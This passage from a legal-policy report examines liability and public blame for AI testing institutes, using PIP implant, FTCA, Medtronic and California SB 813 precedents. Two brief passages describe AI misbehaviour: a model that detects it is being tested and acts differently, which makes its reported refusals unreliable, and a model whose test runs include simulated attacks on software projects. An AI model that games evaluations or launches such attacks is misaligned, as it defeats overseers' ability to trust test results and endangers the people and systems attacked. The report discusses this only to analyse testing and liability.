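The biggest obstacle to a similar claim against an AI testing institute is the institute's legal role. In the 2020 German ruling, TÜV's possible liability depended on rules that gave it a part in protecting patients and made its certificate a condition of sale. UK AISI and CAISI issue no certificate that a developer needs, so a claimant would have to find another legal basis for the institute's duty. The NSA would come closer to TÜV's position if Congress passed the American AI Security Act.

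Without a certificate, it is also harder to prove that a careless test caused the harm. If TÜV had discovered the industrial silicone, it could have withdrawn the certificate and closed the European market to PIP. An AI institute has no such power, so the patient's family would have to show that the developer would have acted on a warning. OpenAI's different responses to the findings on ChatGPT Agent and on Astra suggest that a court could not assume this. Courts would also have to consider the criminal's part in the harm. PIP's fraud did not protect TÜV from liability in France, but TÜV's job included checking whether PIP complied with the rules, whereas an AI institute does not supervise the people who later use a model.

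TÜV was not at fault merely for leaving the implants untested, because the directive did not generally require it to test them. By the same reasoning, an institute that agreed to examine only a model's hacking skills should not be held responsible for the model's medical advice. A precise written scope therefore probably protects a tester better than a general statement that it does not vouch for safety. But a tester can still be negligent within a narrow task, and AI institutes may be more exposed to claims of negligence than TÜV was, because they test the product itself.

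The French reasoning about warning signs seems the easiest to apply to AI testing. A tester need not find everything, but it should notice what is plainly in its own material. Suppose an institute's transcripts repeatedly include remarks by a model that it is probably being tested, and the institute reports the model's refusals as reliable without investigating. Those transcripts would be equivalent to the purchasing records. Like PIP before an announced visit, the model may have behaved differently because it detected the test. An institute could also retest the public version without telling the developer. The Government Accountability Office's covert tests of four chatbots in 2026 were the closest thing to an unannounced inspection.

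PIP's design file named one gel, so using another was clearly a breach. For most dangerous AI capabilities, however, a court would have no such standard, and nobody has set out what a careful tester must do after seeing behaviour like Astra's simulated attacks.

Reliance would matter more to some claimants than to others. A company that bought a model because of a government test would resemble the woman who bought the shoes, and it could probably show that it knew about the test, since developers publicly name the institutes. But the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* used its seal to recommend products, whereas the AI institutes disclaim any endorsement, which would weaken the company's claim considerably. The hospital's patient did not choose the model or read a disclaimer, so the aircraft case is the better comparison. If an English court followed the older cases closely, it might be more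 receptive to a claim by the patient's family than to the hospital's claim for lost income, although the same attack caused both losses.

The German court's argument about incentives applies only in part. Taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI, so neither loses a fee if it displeases a developer. But a developer that dislikes a strict tester could stop giving it early access. Liability to victims might counter that pressure, as it was meant to with TÜV. It might also lead an institute to test fewer models or publish less, just as the judges in the ship case feared that liability would make surveyors defensive. A voluntary tester can decline the next model without losing a fee, but TÜV would have had to give up paid work. A private evaluator that a developer pays is closer to TÜV in this respect, even if it issues no certificate.

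## Whether the state can be sued for a negligent test or approval

TÜV Rheinland is a private company, so patients could sue it under the same rules as any other business. Someone suing a government may face further obstacles. In the United States, the government is immune unless Congress has allowed that type of claim. British and French law let people sue the state more freely, but British judges often decide that a public body owed the victim no duty. The French state defeated the claims over its part in the PIP affair.

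### The United States: policy choices and required steps

Congress gave up part of the federal government's immunity from lawsuits in 1946, through the Federal Tort Claims Act. People can claim for injury, death or lost property if a federal employee caused it through negligence at work and a private person would be liable for the same conduct under the law of the state where it happened. The act has many exceptions. One, the discretionary function exception, bars claims over government acts that involve policy judgment, even if officials abused their discretion. Another bars claims that arise from misrepresentation.

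In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the discretionary function exception protected the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from claims that it had negligently certified an airliner. LSU's *Discretionary Acts* recounts that the plane caught fire in the air and that many of the people on board died of asphyxiation, although it landed. The FAA left the main responsibility for safety with the manufacturer and only spot-checked its work. The Court held that choosing spot checks was a policy decision about how to pursue safety with limited resources. The inspectors' own choices were immune too, because the programme left them to judge how much confidence a manufacturer deserved. The same exception later defeated lawsuits by investors over the securities regulator's failure to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud.

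Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he received a dose of oral polio vaccine in 1979. Within a month he had caught polio from it and was almost completely paralysed. His family sued the government for licensing the vaccine and releasing the batch his dose came from. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988).

The Court first asked whether the officials had a choice. If a statute, regulation or policy tells an official exactly what to do, the exception does not apply. If the official has a choice, that choice is immune only if it rests on considerations of public policy. The Court illustrated this with an earlier case about a lighthouse, explaining that deciding whether to run one is a policy choice but letting its lamp fail is not.

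Federal rules required the licensing agency to receive the manufacturer's test data, examine the vaccine and determine that it met the safety standards. The family could therefore sue if officials had skipped any of these steps. It was less clear whether the family could sue if officials had completed every step but reached the wrong conclusion. The family said the officials only had to apply objective scientific standards, while the government said they had to exercise policy judgment. The Supreme Court left that question to the trial court.

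The claim about the batch matters more for AI testers, because no regulation required the agency to examine every batch. But the family alleged that the agency had adopted a policy of testing them all and blocking any that failed, and that officials had knowingly released a bad one. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the exception did not apply if that was true. An agency can therefore lose its immunity by breaking a firm rule of its own. The Court did not decide whether anyone had been negligent.

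### A wrong appraisal

In 1957 Mr. and Mrs. Neustadt paid $24,000 for a brick house in Virginia. The Federal Housing Administration had inspected the house and appraised it at $22,750 to work out how large a mortgage it could insure. Within a month of moving in, the couple found cracks throughout the house, caused by wet clay shifting under the foundations. A trial court decided that a careful appraiser would have warned them. The court valued the house at $16,000 and awarded them the $8,000 difference from the price they had paid.

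In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award. The couple had argued that they were suing over a careless inspection and that the statement reporting its result was incidental. The Court refused to separate the two, since the inspection had harmed the couple only because they relied on the statement. It found that the appraisal existed to protect the government's insurance funds and that Congress had never meant it to guarantee value to buyers. The statement also included a disclaimer that the appraised value did not establish the sales price, but the Court did not base its ruling on it.

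The judges cited a similar case in which FDA officials sampled imported tomato paste and let it into the country, so the importer accepted delivery. Other federal inspectors then found that the paste failed the FDA's standards and ordered it destroyed. The importer could not recover its loss from the government because its complaint was about a wrong statement of the paste's quality.

The misrepresentation exception has limits. In a footnote to *Neustadt*, the U.S. Supreme Court associated misrepresentation mainly with financial and commercial losses, and said the exception did not cover a ship that ran aground because the lighthouse had failed. In *Block v. Neal* (1983), the Court let a homeowner sue a federal agency for carelessly supervising the construction of her house, because her claim did not depend on anything officials had told her.

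### The United Kingdom: who is owed a duty

Britain has no general statutory exception for policy decisions. Since the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, people have been able to sue government departments for their employees' negligence much as they would sue a private employer. But they must establish a duty of care. In the ship case described earlier, according to The Independent's *No duty owed to cargo owner* (1994), the Court of Appeal asked whether the harm was foreseeable, how close the relationship between the parties was, and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Later judges have used these questions mainly for new kinds of claim and decided familiar ones by following precedent.

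In *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019), two children sued a council that had housed their family next to neighbours who harassed them for years. They argued that its social workers should have protected them. The UK Supreme Court held that the ordinary rules of negligence apply to public bodies. Under those rules, people generally have no duty to protect strangers from harm by somebody else, and a statutory power to help does not alone create one. A public body can owe such a duty if it made the danger worse, or if it assumed responsibility for someone, for instance by providing a service that person could be expected to rely on. The council had investigated and monitored the children's situation, but the judges did not consider this enough to create a duty.

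In *Reeman and Another v. Department of Transport and Others* (1997), a surveyor had made an arithmetical error in calculating a fishing boat's stability. The Reemans bought the boat with its government safety certificate, and lost money when the department withdrew the certificate. The Court of Appeal found no duty to protect them from that loss, because the certificate was meant to promote safety at sea, and they had used it to judge a purchase. To recover a financial loss of this kind, a claimant has to show that the official made the statement for an identifiable group that included the claimant, for the purpose the claimant used it for, and with that kind of transaction in mind. The Reemans and the Neustadts lost under different rules, but both had relied on an official inspection made for someone else's purpose.

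*Perrett v Collins*, the light aircraft case, would have been a closer precedent if the boat had capsized and drowned its crew. The judges in that case spoke of protecting both passengers and people on the ground. But the aircraft could not legally take off without the inspector's certificate.

But scientists without that kind of control won in *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006). The British Geological Survey had tested water from wells in Bangladesh for various substances, but not for arsenic. A man who became ill from arsenic in his drinking water claimed that the survey's report had led the local authorities to think the water was safe, which was in effect a complaint about an implied endorsement. The House of Lords rejected his claim, mainly because the geologists had no control over the water supply or responsibility for it.

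### The French state and PIP

By 2016, women with PIP implants had few others to sue besides the French state. *Prothèses PIP* (Lantero, 2021) explains that PIP's insurance had paid about €450 to each victim it covered and that TÜV seemed likely to escape liability. Some women therefore sued the state, arguing that its medicines agency should have uncovered the fraud earlier. TÜV was responsible for certifying the implants, while the agency collected reports of faulty devices and could suspend sales of dangerous ones.

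The Conseil d'État (2020), France's highest administrative court, made these claims easier in principle. French judges sometimes hold the state liable only for gross fault, as they did in 2018 in a case about the intelligence services' surveillance of the terrorist Mohamed Merah. But any fault by the medicines agency would be enough if it had caused direct and certain harm. Lantero points out that the court had grounds for requiring gross fault, since the agency's powers were limited and PIP had set out to deceive it, but public health weighed more heavily.

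The woman in that case still lost, because when she received her implants in February 2006 the agency had no information that should have made it suspicious. Rupture reports stayed at a normal level until 2007, and analyses of PIP's implants in 2002 and 2003 had given results similar to those of other brands. TÜV had kept renewing its certificates and had passed on no concerns. TÜV's clean results helped excuse the state for not investigating further, although French civil courts have since found that TÜV overlooked a warning in the records its auditors checked. The Conseil d'État did not say whether a certifier's fault could relieve the state of liability.

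A second woman had received PIP implants on 30 November 2009, and a tribunal in Besançon had ordered the state to pay her €3,000. By the time of her operation, the evidence of a problem was much stronger. Surgeons had sent the agency between 6 and 12 reports a year about PIP implants until 2007, but 34 in 2008. In October 2009 one surgeon reported 13 destroyed implants. On 26 November, four days before her operation, the agency received an informant's letter with photographs of drums of a different raw material. It called PIP to a meeting on 18 December and inspected the company the following March.

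The tribunal considered the wait until December negligent. In *Ministre des solidarités et de la santé c/ Mme F* (2020), the Conseil d'État overturned the award and sent the case back. The agency had analysed the 2008 reports in April and August 2009 and found a rate comparable to that of other manufacturers. The judges thought it had reacted quickly enough to the new information in the autumn.

The Tribunal administratif de Montreuil (2019) had taken a harsher view of the same year, finding the state at fault from April 2009, when the agency received the 2008 figures, until the meeting in December. The woman who sued got no compensation, because she had received her implants in 2005, before the delay, and could not show that the delay had caused her any further harm. The finding of fault is hard to reconcile with the later rulings, which Lantero believes ended compensation claims against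 the state over PIP.

The state fared worse in court over Mediator, a diabetes drug that doctors also prescribed as an appetite suppressant and that caused heart disease. Unlike the implants, the drug had needed the state's own authorisation. A Paris tribunal found the state at fault from July 1999 onward for not suspending or withdrawing that authorisation, and the Conseil d'État reviewed the judgment in 2016.

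### A dangerous capability that the tester missed

Suppose a government institute agrees to test a new model's hacking skills. A fault in the institute's testing software cuts the model off partway through every long task, nobody notices, and the institute tells the developer that it found no serious capability. The developer reports this in its system card and releases the model. A criminal then uses the model to shut down a hospital's network. A patient dies, and her family sues the government.

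If the institute is CAISI, the clause in Executive Order 14409 that denies any enforceable rights would not settle whether the family can sue, because they would rely on the Federal Tort Claims Act. They would first need a state law under which a private tester would be liable. Many state courts follow a rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. Under this rule, someone who carelessly performs a service for another can be liable for physical harm to a third party if he should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect third parties and the other person relied on it. The system card would help show that the developer relied on CAISI. But a company can decide on a launch for other reasons and cite the test afterwards, so emails showing that executives waited for CAISI's result would be much better evidence.

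The discretionary function exception would probably protect CAISI's decisions to test this model and to spend its three weeks on hacking rather than chemistry, which are much like the FAA's choice of spot checks. The family would do better to focus on the software fault, since nobody decided as a matter of policy to cut the model off. The government could reply that how long staff spent looking for faults was also a choice about resources. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court presumed that when official policy leaves employees a choice, they make it on policy grounds. A court could rule for either side on the software fault.

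The government would also invoke the misrepresentation exception, arguing that CAISI only gave the developer a wrong answer. The family could reply that a death is not a commercial loss and that the patient did not rely on any statement. This is a good reply, but the rest of their case weakens it, because the more they prove that the developer relied on CAISI's findings, the easier it is to argue that the harm came from misinformation.

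Getting evidence may be just as hard. The Supreme Court expected that the Berkovitz family might prove their case with documents obtained in the lawsuit. But if the test had been part of the classified process under Executive Order 14409, the family might never learn that the software had failed.

If the institute is UK AISI, the family would sue the department it belongs to. The American exceptions would not apply, but *Poole* would make it hard to establish a duty of care, because a criminal attacked the hospital with a company's product and AISI failed to warn of the danger. The family's best argument would be that the test made the danger worse. If the developer had planned to hold the model back until an outsider had checked it, the false reassurance led to its release. If the developer would have released it anyway, the careless test left the patient no worse off than no test would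 have.

Assumption of responsibility would be no easier to prove, because AISI never dealt with the patient and has publicly disclaimed responsibility for release decisions. The disclaimer would not be an automatic defence, because under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which also applies to government departments, a notice cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence. But AISI's statements about the limits of its role may still help persuade a judge that it never took on a duty to the patient.

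AISI is more like the geologists in *Sutradhar* than the aircraft inspector, because it cannot keep a model off the market. If the family complained that AISI had tested the wrong things, they would probably lose under *Sutradhar*. They have a better case over the software fault, because the geologists were sued over a test they had not run, whereas AISI made a mistake in one that it did run.

In either country, the family would also have to prove causation, which is hard because neither institute can stop a release. The Montreuil ruling suggests that causation would still be hard to prove even if the family proved fault.

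A company that lost money after buying the model because of the test would have an even weaker claim, like the Neustadts in the United States and the Reemans in Britain. A developer whose product the institute wrongly called dangerous would also struggle. In *Harris v Evans and Health and Safety Executive* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that a safety inspector who had made negligently excessive demands on the operators of a bungee jump owed them no duty of care. In an American case cited in *Neustadt*, a farmer could not recover what he lost by selling healthy cattle cheaply after federal agents mistakenly reported that they were diseased. A government tester therefore has little reason to fear a lawsuit over financial losses from either a missed danger or a false alarm.

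### Would fixed test steps weaken American immunity?

*Berkovitz* suggests that a government tester that must follow fixed steps would be easier to sue than one that can test as it sees fit. This is an inference, since the case was about vaccines and an agency that could refuse a licence.

If CAISI's rules required staff to read a sample of transcripts by hand before reporting a result, staff who skipped this would be breaking a specific instruction, and the discretionary function exception should not apply. If the rules instead told staff to read transcripts where practical, the government could defend the same omission as a judgement about how to use limited time, even though the patient died in both cases.

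An agency's exposure to lawsuits depends less on whether developers take part voluntarily than on whether the agency must follow fixed steps. An agency can bind itself to such steps, as the Berkovitz family alleged the vaccine agency had done for vaccine batches, and it can do so even in a voluntary programme. A compulsory review can leave officials free to choose what to examine, as the FAA's did. If Congress passed the American AI Security Act, the NSA's exposure would depend largely on whether the law or the NSA's own rules required it to run specific tests.

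*Holbrook v. United States* (2012) is evidence against reading *Berkovitz* too broadly. FAA regulations required a multistep certification process, yet a federal appeals court held that an inspector's original certification of an aircraft was immune. A list of required steps therefore does not remove immunity if officials must still use policy judgment to carry them out. An AI tester might have to run a hacking test but remain free to decide how many attempts the model gets, and those decisions could stay immune. Outcomes are also hard to predict. A report from ACUS (1987), a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, found that the Supreme Court's earlier tests for the exception were vague and their application far from certain. The Court clarified the rule a year later but left open how it applies to a wrong scientific judgment.

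That open question may become more important as AI testing matures. While experts disagree about how to test a model, a government can more plausibly describe its staff's choices as judgements about priorities. Once experts settle on standard methods, departing from them will look more like a mistake. A tester that worries about lawsuits would have a reason to write "should" instead of "must" in its procedures, even where a firm rule would make the test more reliable. Congress could remove this incentive by stating in law whether people may sue over a missed step.

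## Whether a government test protects the developer in court

The family of the patient who died in the hypothetical hospital attack would probably sue the model's developer before they considered suing a government, because the developer made the product, has money, and has no sovereign immunity. The developer's lawyers would certainly mention that a government institute had tested the model before release.

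A developer can currently offer a voluntary test by CAISI or UK AISI as evidence that it took reasonable care, but the test is unlikely to support any of three stronger protections. The first is a compliance defence, the argument that meeting official requirements excludes or reduces liability. The second is a safe harbour, a law that protects companies that meet stated conditions. The third is preemption, in which US federal law displaces the state law on which most injury claims rest. Preemption can end a case before a jury hears it.

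### A test as evidence of care

A developer doesn't need a special law to tell a jury about a government test. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, told state legislators that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards or reasonable safety practices. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes this in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), its analysis of an AI bill discussed below.

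For the test to help much, the developer would have to show that it had acted on the findings and that the institute had tested a version close to the released one for the kind of harm that occurred. A hacking test would be relevant to the hospital attack but would not help in a case about bad medical advice. The family's lawyer could also cite the tester's disclaimers. UK AISI gives developers its feedback without any warranty of accuracy, which protects the institute but makes the feedback less useful to a developer in court.

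Secrecy is another obstacle. If the test was part of the classified process under Executive Order 14409, the developer might not be allowed to explain what officials examined. Without that explanation, a jury would have little reason to be impressed by the test.

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product no matter how careful it was. A government test might help show that the model was not defective, but proof that the developer was careful would not defeat the claim. American courts have not settled when an AI model counts as a product for this purpose.

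### A pacemaker and a catheter

Preemption offers a manufacturer the most protection, and two cases against the device maker Medtronic show what kind of official review it requires. The 1976 law that created federal oversight of medical devices bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

Lora Lohr's Medtronic pacemaker failed and left her with a complete heart block that required emergency surgery. According to Quimbee's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr*, her doctor thought a defect in the pacemaker's leads was the likely cause, and she sued in Florida for negligence and strict liability. The pacemaker had reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one. The FDA then clears the device, but does not let the manufacturer present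 clearance as approval. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that the average 510(k) review took under 20 hours and that the agency considered only equivalence, no matter how unsafe the older device might be. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law did not block Lohr's claims.

In the same year, a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The label advised against using it in arteries like his and gave a pressure limit of eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to ten, and the catheter burst. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued under New York law over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

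The catheter in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) had gone through premarket approval, which requires the FDA to find a reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. The agency spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 barred the claims against the manufacturer.

The Court first found that the federal government had imposed requirements on this particular device, because Medtronic had to make the catheter almost exactly as its application described and needed permission for any change that affected safety. The 510(k) process, by contrast, exempts a device from full safety review. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2008) gave the same explanation of why Lohr could sue and Riegel could not.

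The majority then held that a claim for negligence or strict liability imposes a state "requirement", since the threat of damages pushes a manufacturer to change its design. Justice Scalia added that a jury sees the person a design injured but not the patients it helped. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, found it hard to believe that Congress had removed every judicial remedy for injured patients without comment. The majority replied that the text of the clause did remove them.

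The protection has limits. The trial court had not barred a claim that Medtronic made the catheter negligently by breaking federal rules, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether the Riegels had other claims of that type. Most devices also never go through approval. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through the 510(k) process and approved 32, so about 99% had not had the review that protected Medtronic.

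### An approved drug with a weak warning

The majority in *Riegel* noted that the preemption clause covers devices, not drugs, and left open whether drug approval might bar lawsuits in some other way. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) resolved much of that question. Diana Levine, a musician, was injected with the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a method that can let the drug into an artery. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA had approved the drug and its label, which warned of the danger but did not prohibit the method. A Vermont jury found the warning inadequate.

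Wyeth argued that it could not both keep the label the FDA had approved and satisfy the jury. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. FDA rules allowed a manufacturer to strengthen a warning before seeking approval for the change, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have refused. Wyeth therefore remained responsible for its label even though the FDA had approved it.

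Approval by itself did not decide either case. Medtronic was protected by a preemption clause and could not change its catheter without permission. Wyeth had no such clause and could have made its product safer on its own.

### Federal AI law after *Riegel*

A CAISI test resembles premarket approval because it concerns one particular product. In most other respects it is weaker than even 510(k) clearance, because a pacemaker manufacturer needs clearance to sell the device, whereas an AI developer needs nothing from CAISI. The testers do not determine whether a model is reasonably safe, and the developer may change the model the next day. No federal statute contains a preemption clause for such tests. A test also does not stop a developer from adding safeguards, so an argument like Wyeth's would probably fail too.

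Executive Order 14409 does not change this. Its framework is voluntary, so a state jury's verdict would have no federal requirement to conflict with.

A compulsory review might lead to a different result. Suppose Congress passed the American AI Security Act, with its mandatory NSA reviews, and added a clause like the one for medical devices. A developer that had made the changes the NSA demanded could compare itself with Medtronic in *Riegel*. A developer that released its model because the NSA had missed its deadline would be closer to Medtronic in *Lohr*, since nobody had completed a safety review. Both models would be legal to sell, but people injured by the second would have a better chance of suing.

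The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that another proposal, the Great American AI Act, would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the draft would put a Center for AI Standards and Innovation into statute and have it license private organisations to audit frontier developers. Large developers would have to hire one of these organisations twice a year. The committee's summary mentions enforcement by the Attorney General but no immunity for a company with a good audit. A limited search found no federal bill that offers immunity in return for a government test.

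A preemption bill could still affect injury claims without mentioning them. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court held that, unless something indicates otherwise, a reference by Congress to a state's "requirements" includes the duties that courts enforce through damages. If a federal law barred state "requirements" on the safety of frontier models, developers would argue that it also barred negligence claims. They could make that argument whether or not anyone had tested the model. Congress could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence to the bill that preserves injury claims.

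### The European Union's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A test that shows only how careful the developer was would therefore be of limited use to the developer's defence.

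Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity, and a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. If the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm the claimant suffered, the court must presume a defect, though the manufacturer can rebut this. A manufacturer that met every requirement gets no presumption that its product was safe.

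The directive contains a narrow compliance defence. The manufacturer must prove that legal requirements caused the defect, for instance because a law required the feature that did the damage. A voluntary government test imposes no legal requirement, so it cannot support this defence.

A clean result might be more useful for another defence, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may withhold this defence in some circumstances. Because the standard is what anyone could have discovered, one institute's failure to find the defect in three weeks would not meet it alone. UK AISI has reported that models solve some tasks only with very large computing budgets, so a claimant could argue that a longer test would have revealed the danger.

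Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used purely for work, and loss of data that is not used for work at all. The patient's family could sue, but the hospital could not recover its lost income. If a defect in the model had contributed to the death, the criminal's involvement would not reduce the developer's liability to the family. The family would still have to prove the defect, and it is far from settled that a court would consider a model defective because a criminal can get past its safeguards.

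### What California left of its safe harbour

California considered giving developers much stronger protection. In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of his bill SB 813 with a plan for certifying AI. Under that draft, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the defendant would have had an affirmative defence, which Pillsbury called a "certification shield". This would have defeated a claim even if the claimant proved negligence. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

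The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the shield would also cover businesses that used a certified product. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts cars that use it on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which contrary evidence could overcome. This was a large concession, because the presumption would give the developer little extra protection. A claimant who alleges negligence normally has to produce evidence of it anyway, and a strict liability claim does not depend on whether the developer took care.

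| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care, for developers only |
| January 2026 | None |
| June 2026 | None |
| Enacted September 2026 | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

The bill stalled in May 2025 and no longer contained the presumption when it moved again in January, according to the amendment dates in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The June draft did not include the sentence about evidence, which legislators added during the summer. The governor signed the bill on 9 September.

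Under the enacted text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), if someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified in the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Audits are voluntary, and the law contains no immunity, affirmative defence or presumption. It also does not make a company liable solely for failing to meet one of its standards, but a claimant could probably still cite that failure as evidence.

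Even this modest rule will take time to matter. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, but the state agency in charge has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will choose "independent verification organizations", which replaced the certifiers in the first draft.

A test by CAISI or UK AISI probably would not count. The law defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, whereas a government hacking test examines the model. But the sentence about evidence refers only to "an audit" and does not specify who must conduct it, so a developer could argue that a government test qualifies if it followed a standard California had identified. Winning that argument would gain the developer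 little, since a court could already hear about the test under the ordinary rules.

The rule can help claimants as well as developers, because it makes the fact of the audit relevant whatever the auditor found. A claimant could use an audit that had identified the weakness a criminal later exploited.

### Should testing earn protection?

Supporters of the 2025 drafts saw legal protection as a way to get companies to accept outside scrutiny. According to the bill's findings, a lower risk of lawsuits would encourage investment and reward good practice. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the framework as predictable and voluntary, but warned lawmakers against settling too early what the rules should be and who should certify compliance. The argument for protection has some force for government testing, because a developer can refuse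 a test. If it expects any bad finding to lead to a lawsuit, a promise of protection may persuade it to take part.

Five American developers have signed agreements with CAISI even though no law gives them immunity for doing so. They may value the findings, want good relations with the government, or hope to avoid compulsory rules. Such an incentive may matter more to companies that have not signed.

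Opponents thought the bill's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. A business using the product would have a reason not to look for them at all, the committee said, since it could lose the shield only through intentional misconduct. Certifiers competing for clients might also lower their standards, and the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. CAISI and UK AISI are government institutes that don't compete for fees, so the worry about lower standards applies less to them.

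In the earlier invented example, 76 of the 976 models with a clean result had a serious flaw, and in 60 of those 76 the flaw lay outside the area the tests covered. A complete defence for every model with a clean result would protect the developers of all 76. In 60 of those cases (79%), a victim would lose the right to compensation because of a test that did not cover the flaw.

A legislature could limit the shield to the risks that the institute tested. The shield would then protect the developers of the other 16 models, whose flaws the institute looked for and missed. These developers have a better claim to leniency, since they asked a competent outsider to check for the problem. But the injured person would still bear the loss, and probably could not recover it from the institute either. If legislators want to reward testing, a weak presumption limited to the tested risk seems easier to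 defend than immunity, because a victim could still prove that the developer was careless.

### When the test helps the other side

A test can also hurt a developer by proving that the developer knew about a danger. Suppose that GPT-6 Astra attacked a real open-source project and the attack spread to a hospital that used the software. The victims' lawyers could cite OpenAI's own system card, according to which UK AISI had seen such attacks in 60 of 499 simulated runs. OpenAI could reply that the model may have recognised the simulation, that clearer instructions nearly eliminated the behaviour, and that the company monitors the model. But it could hardly claim that the attack was unforeseeable. In many American states, proof that a company knowingly disregarded a serious danger can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

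The developer's response to a finding may therefore matter more than the finding itself. When CAISI reported weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them. If someone later exploited a different weakness, those fixes would help OpenAI show that it took warnings seriously.

Publishing a bad result gives claimants evidence, but it also warns customers. The warning may help the developer defend against a claim by a company that read it and used the model carelessly. It would not help much against a claim by the hospital's patient, who had no reason to read a system card.

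Findings kept private may still end up in court. American claimants can demand relevant documents from the other side, and under the EU directive courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that data companies share through the new federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities might later be subpoenaed, although a 2015 law may protect some of it. Pillsbury advises developers to keep clear records of their capability assessments, security reviews and release approvals. Those records could show that a company took a finding seriously, or that executives read it and released the model unchanged.

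Refusing to be tested also carries a risk. Ropes & Gray expect that a voluntary framework with wide participation may become a standard of care. If most large developers let the government test their models, a claimant could ask why the defendant did not, and what a test would have found.

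## Who takes the blame in public after harm

On 10 April 2013, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that investors defrauded by Bernard Madoff could not sue the US government for failing to stop him. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, had looked into Madoff's business several times and missed the fraud. In the opinion, published by FindLaw, the judges admitted to "antipathy for the SEC's conduct". The SEC did not have to pay the investors, but it had already lost several senior officials and faced a Senate hearing about its failure.

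Courts follow rules about duty, causation and immunity when they decide who must pay, but legislators, journalists and victims' families can blame anyone, even if there is a disclaimer. An agency with complete immunity in court can therefore still lose its leaders, budget or credibility. UK AISI and CAISI would be hard to sue, so public blame is probably the greater risk for them.

### What blame-avoidance theory predicts

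Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to a "negativity bias" in voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, find scapegoats, leave unpopular decisions to others, or back the popular side once they see where opinion is heading.

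In *The Blame Game*, Hood applied the idea to government bodies at every level. Officials avoid blame partly through spin and partly through how they set up organisations, for example by giving a risky task to a separate agency. Hood doesn't think blame is all bad, since arguing about it can help establish who was responsible. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish between what officials do when they expect blame and what they do once they are blamed. UK AISI's early statement that it would not be responsible for release decisions could be an example of the first, although it also accurately describes the institute's powers.

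Weaver wrote about politicians, so applying his theory to a testing institute takes some guesswork. The institute would get little credit for a year without attacks, because few people hear about an attack that a repaired fault prevented. After a disaster, a minister could say that the government had relied on its experts, and the developer could cite the test. People who think a government test works like FDA approval might not accept the institute's answer that it had no power to stop the release.

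Politicians should also find it easier to blame a separate institute than their own office. If CAISI's staff report to the White House, even informally, the president will find it harder to blame others for CAISI's mistakes.

The theory leaves open whether the developer would be blamed less. The tester might draw blame away from it, which would make taking part in a test an easy way for the developer to protect itself. Or people might blame the tester as well, without thinking any better of the developer.

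In *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, Hood, Jennings and colleagues studied serious failures in school-leaving exams in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002. They tested whether officials first deny that there is a problem, then deny that it is their fault, and only then accept responsibility. They also estimated how each response affected the level of blame the next day. The findings did not fit the hypothesis precisely, but they were consistent with the general idea that officials try to limit blame.

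### Madoff and the SEC

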